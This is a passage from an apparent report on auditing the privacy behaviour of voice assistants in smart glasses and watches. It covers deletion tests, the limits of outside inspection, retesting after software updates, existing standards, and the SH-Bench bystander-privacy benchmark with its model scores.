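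To test deletion, the auditor plants a phrase, deletes it by following the manufacturer's instructions, and searches for it again. The auditor needs to search more than once because the companies' rules allow delays. The searches could take place immediately and after two, 30 and 90 days. Ninety days is Meta's limit for deleting a false wake it has recognized.

The search also has to cover more than one menu. In the Hamburg examination, deleting the chat history left the same queries in a separate voice activity log, and withdrawing permission to store voice recordings did not delete earlier recordings. The investigators also filed data access requests to see what Meta logged. The test should list the places where the phrase survived, because a wearer could not tell from a single percentage where to look.

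Wearers must also be able to complete the deletion themselves. De Clark and colleagues asked young adults to turn off voice history, delete stored commands and verify the changes, in a random order on each device. An evaluation of glasses or watches could use the same tasks with more participants.

### What outsiders cannot verify

Outside auditors can test only the device behavior they can observe. Schönherr and colleagues got furthest by installing code on their Echo that saved its encryption keys, which let them decrypt its traffic.

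The Hamburg investigators could not do this with Meta's glasses. Most of the app's traffic was unreadable, and the one channel they could decrypt carried diagnostic details such as the device model. The memory chip in the glasses had no accessible contacts, and standard adapters couldn't read it. The phone app did keep a log with the time of each voice request, the stages of listening and processing, and the assistant's reply. Auditors could use such a log to time activations, but because Meta's software writes it, it may omit activations that the software failed to register.

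Apple's watch is even harder to inspect because its design prevents anyone, including auditors, from accessing the Secure Exclave. Auditors can therefore only partly test several of Apple's claims.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siri Recap favors the wearer's own conversations | Whether facts from other conversations reach the summaries | What the watch processed and then dropped |
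| Summaries omit certain sensitive data | Whether invented card numbers appear | Whether the servers received them |
| Deleting a summary removes it from all synced devices | Every synced device | Any copy on a server |
| No audio recording exists | Accessible files, and how much data the phone sends | The contents of the Secure Exclave |

The amount of data a phone uploads can be useful evidence even when the auditor can't read the data. Ten minutes of speech takes up 1.2 megabytes at 16 kilobits a second, a typical rate for compressed speech, and 75 kilobytes at 1 kilobit a second, which is far below normal phone quality. A 700-word condensed transcript needs only about 4 kilobytes, plus some overhead for encryption. If the phone sends 20 kilobytes after a ten-minute conversation, it has almost certainly not sent the full audio, though it could send it later. A larger upload would prove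 little, because it might contain photos or a backup. The auditor has to measure what the phone sends to the internet, since the watch sends audio to the phone by design.

Manufacturers could make audits much more conclusive by letting owners export an event log, which would help most people. The log would not need to contain any speech. For each event, it could record the time, the detector's score, the result of each later check, the number of seconds of audio sent and when that audio was deleted.

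Auditors could confirm that the log is complete by using research devices, which are ordinary products that the manufacturer has unlocked for inspection. These devices would have to run the same detector as the versions sold in shops. Auditors could check this by playing the same scenes to both.

Inspectable server software would help evaluators check what is stored, and Apple already invites experts to inspect its Private Cloud Compute servers. But the watch and phone decide which speech to process before the servers receive anything, so inspecting the servers can't show whether a summary came from a stranger's conversation.

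### Testing again after an update

An audit describes one version of a product. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was updating its second-generation glasses to detect tampering with the recording light. The Hamburg investigators mainly examined the first generation, so their results can't show whether the update works. Meta had also added a button in spring 2026 for deleting all chats, after the investigators found in autumn 2025 that users could not delete them in bulk.

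Every report should therefore list the device model, software and app versions, region, language and settings. Updates can also disrupt the measurement method. Dubois and colleagues warned that their traffic thresholds might need to be revised if a manufacturer changed how much data its speaker normally sends.

Repeating the full protocol after every update would be impractical. A shorter retest could consist of the scripted scenes, 60 genuine calls and 72 hours of recordings, with the full protocol repeated once a year or after a major change. Part of the test material should stay the same so that results can be compared. The rest should be new and unpublished, since a manufacturer could train its detector on the material that is reused.

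Small changes between versions are hard to confirm. Suppose a device misfires 20 times before an update and 10 times afterwards, over the same number of hours. Even if the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten.

### Existing standards and benchmarks

A brief search found no standard or certification scheme that covers all these measures for a wearable. The closest is ETSI's specification, which defines false accept and false reject rates and describes the test room in detail, including the positions of the furniture. Its metrics do not cover uploads, storage or indicators. It excludes devices meant for use within two meters of the speaker, which rules out watches and glasses. It sets no pass marks, leaving performance requirements "open for further study".

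Its test for false accepts is also ambiguous. The main text requires a room with "Acoustic Condition 3", but the table it cites defines only Conditions 1 and 2, and the example test plan uses Condition 2. Two laboratories could both follow the specification and test the same speaker in rooms with different acoustics.

Manufacturers that build Alexa into their products have had to pass Amazon's certification. A 2022 presentation by the engineering firm Surfaceink lists false rejection and false alarm rates among the acoustic tests, along with response accuracy and two kinds of delay. These tests measure how well the assistant works for its user but don't cover what it captures from other people.

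China has two newer documents that cover smart glasses. One is GB/Z 177-2026, a national standard from May 2026 that grades the intelligence of AI devices (CGTN, 2026). Intelligence is separate from privacy, so a capable pair of glasses could still record the wrong people.

China's voluntary code of conduct for smart glasses, issued in June 2026, asks manufacturers to collect as little data as possible, indicate clearly when a camera or microphone is active, and obtain the user's explicit consent before recording, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China issues industry code of conduct for smart glasses*. An auditor would need something like a notice rate to decide whether an indicator is clear. TNW's *China wants a light on the glasses when they record* notes that the code regulates acts of recording, while companies now sell glasses with assistants that listen continuously.

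Researchers have also begun to test whether AI models protect bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SH-Bench, a benchmark with a test set of 200 recordings, each with a main speaker and a bystander. Pairs of volunteers recorded half of them from scripts set in places such as a café, a gym and a waiting room. The researchers made the other half by mixing recordings of meetings, with the bystander 10 decibels quieter than the main speaker.

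Each recording comes with five multiple-choice questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander, and "I don't know" is always an option. In general mode, the model should answer everything. In selective mode, the researchers describe the main speaker and tell the model to ignore everyone else, so the right answer to any question about the bystander is "I don't know". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four accuracies:

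score = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

This kind of average is low if any of the four scores is low, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would score zero even though it would protect every bystander.

| Model | Main speaker, general | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
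| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 95.7% | 32.9% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 34.0% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2% | 93.7% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, after privacy training | 97.4% | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

Llama-Omni 2's results show why the other three accuracies matter. The model withheld information about the bystander 87 percent of the time, but in the same mode it also failed most questions about the main speaker. The privacy training greatly improved Step-Audio-2-mini, though part of the gain may come from familiarity, since the researchers made the training recordings the same way as the artificial half of the test.

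Auditors could reuse SH-Bench's paired questions and its penalty for refusing everything. But Zhan and colleagues tested models on audio files rather than testing devices in a room, and they measured what a model reveals after it has received the bystander's words. A watch that uploaded a stranger's phone call and then refused to answer questions about it could score well on SH-Bench despite high totals for seconds uploaded and minutes of unintended capture.
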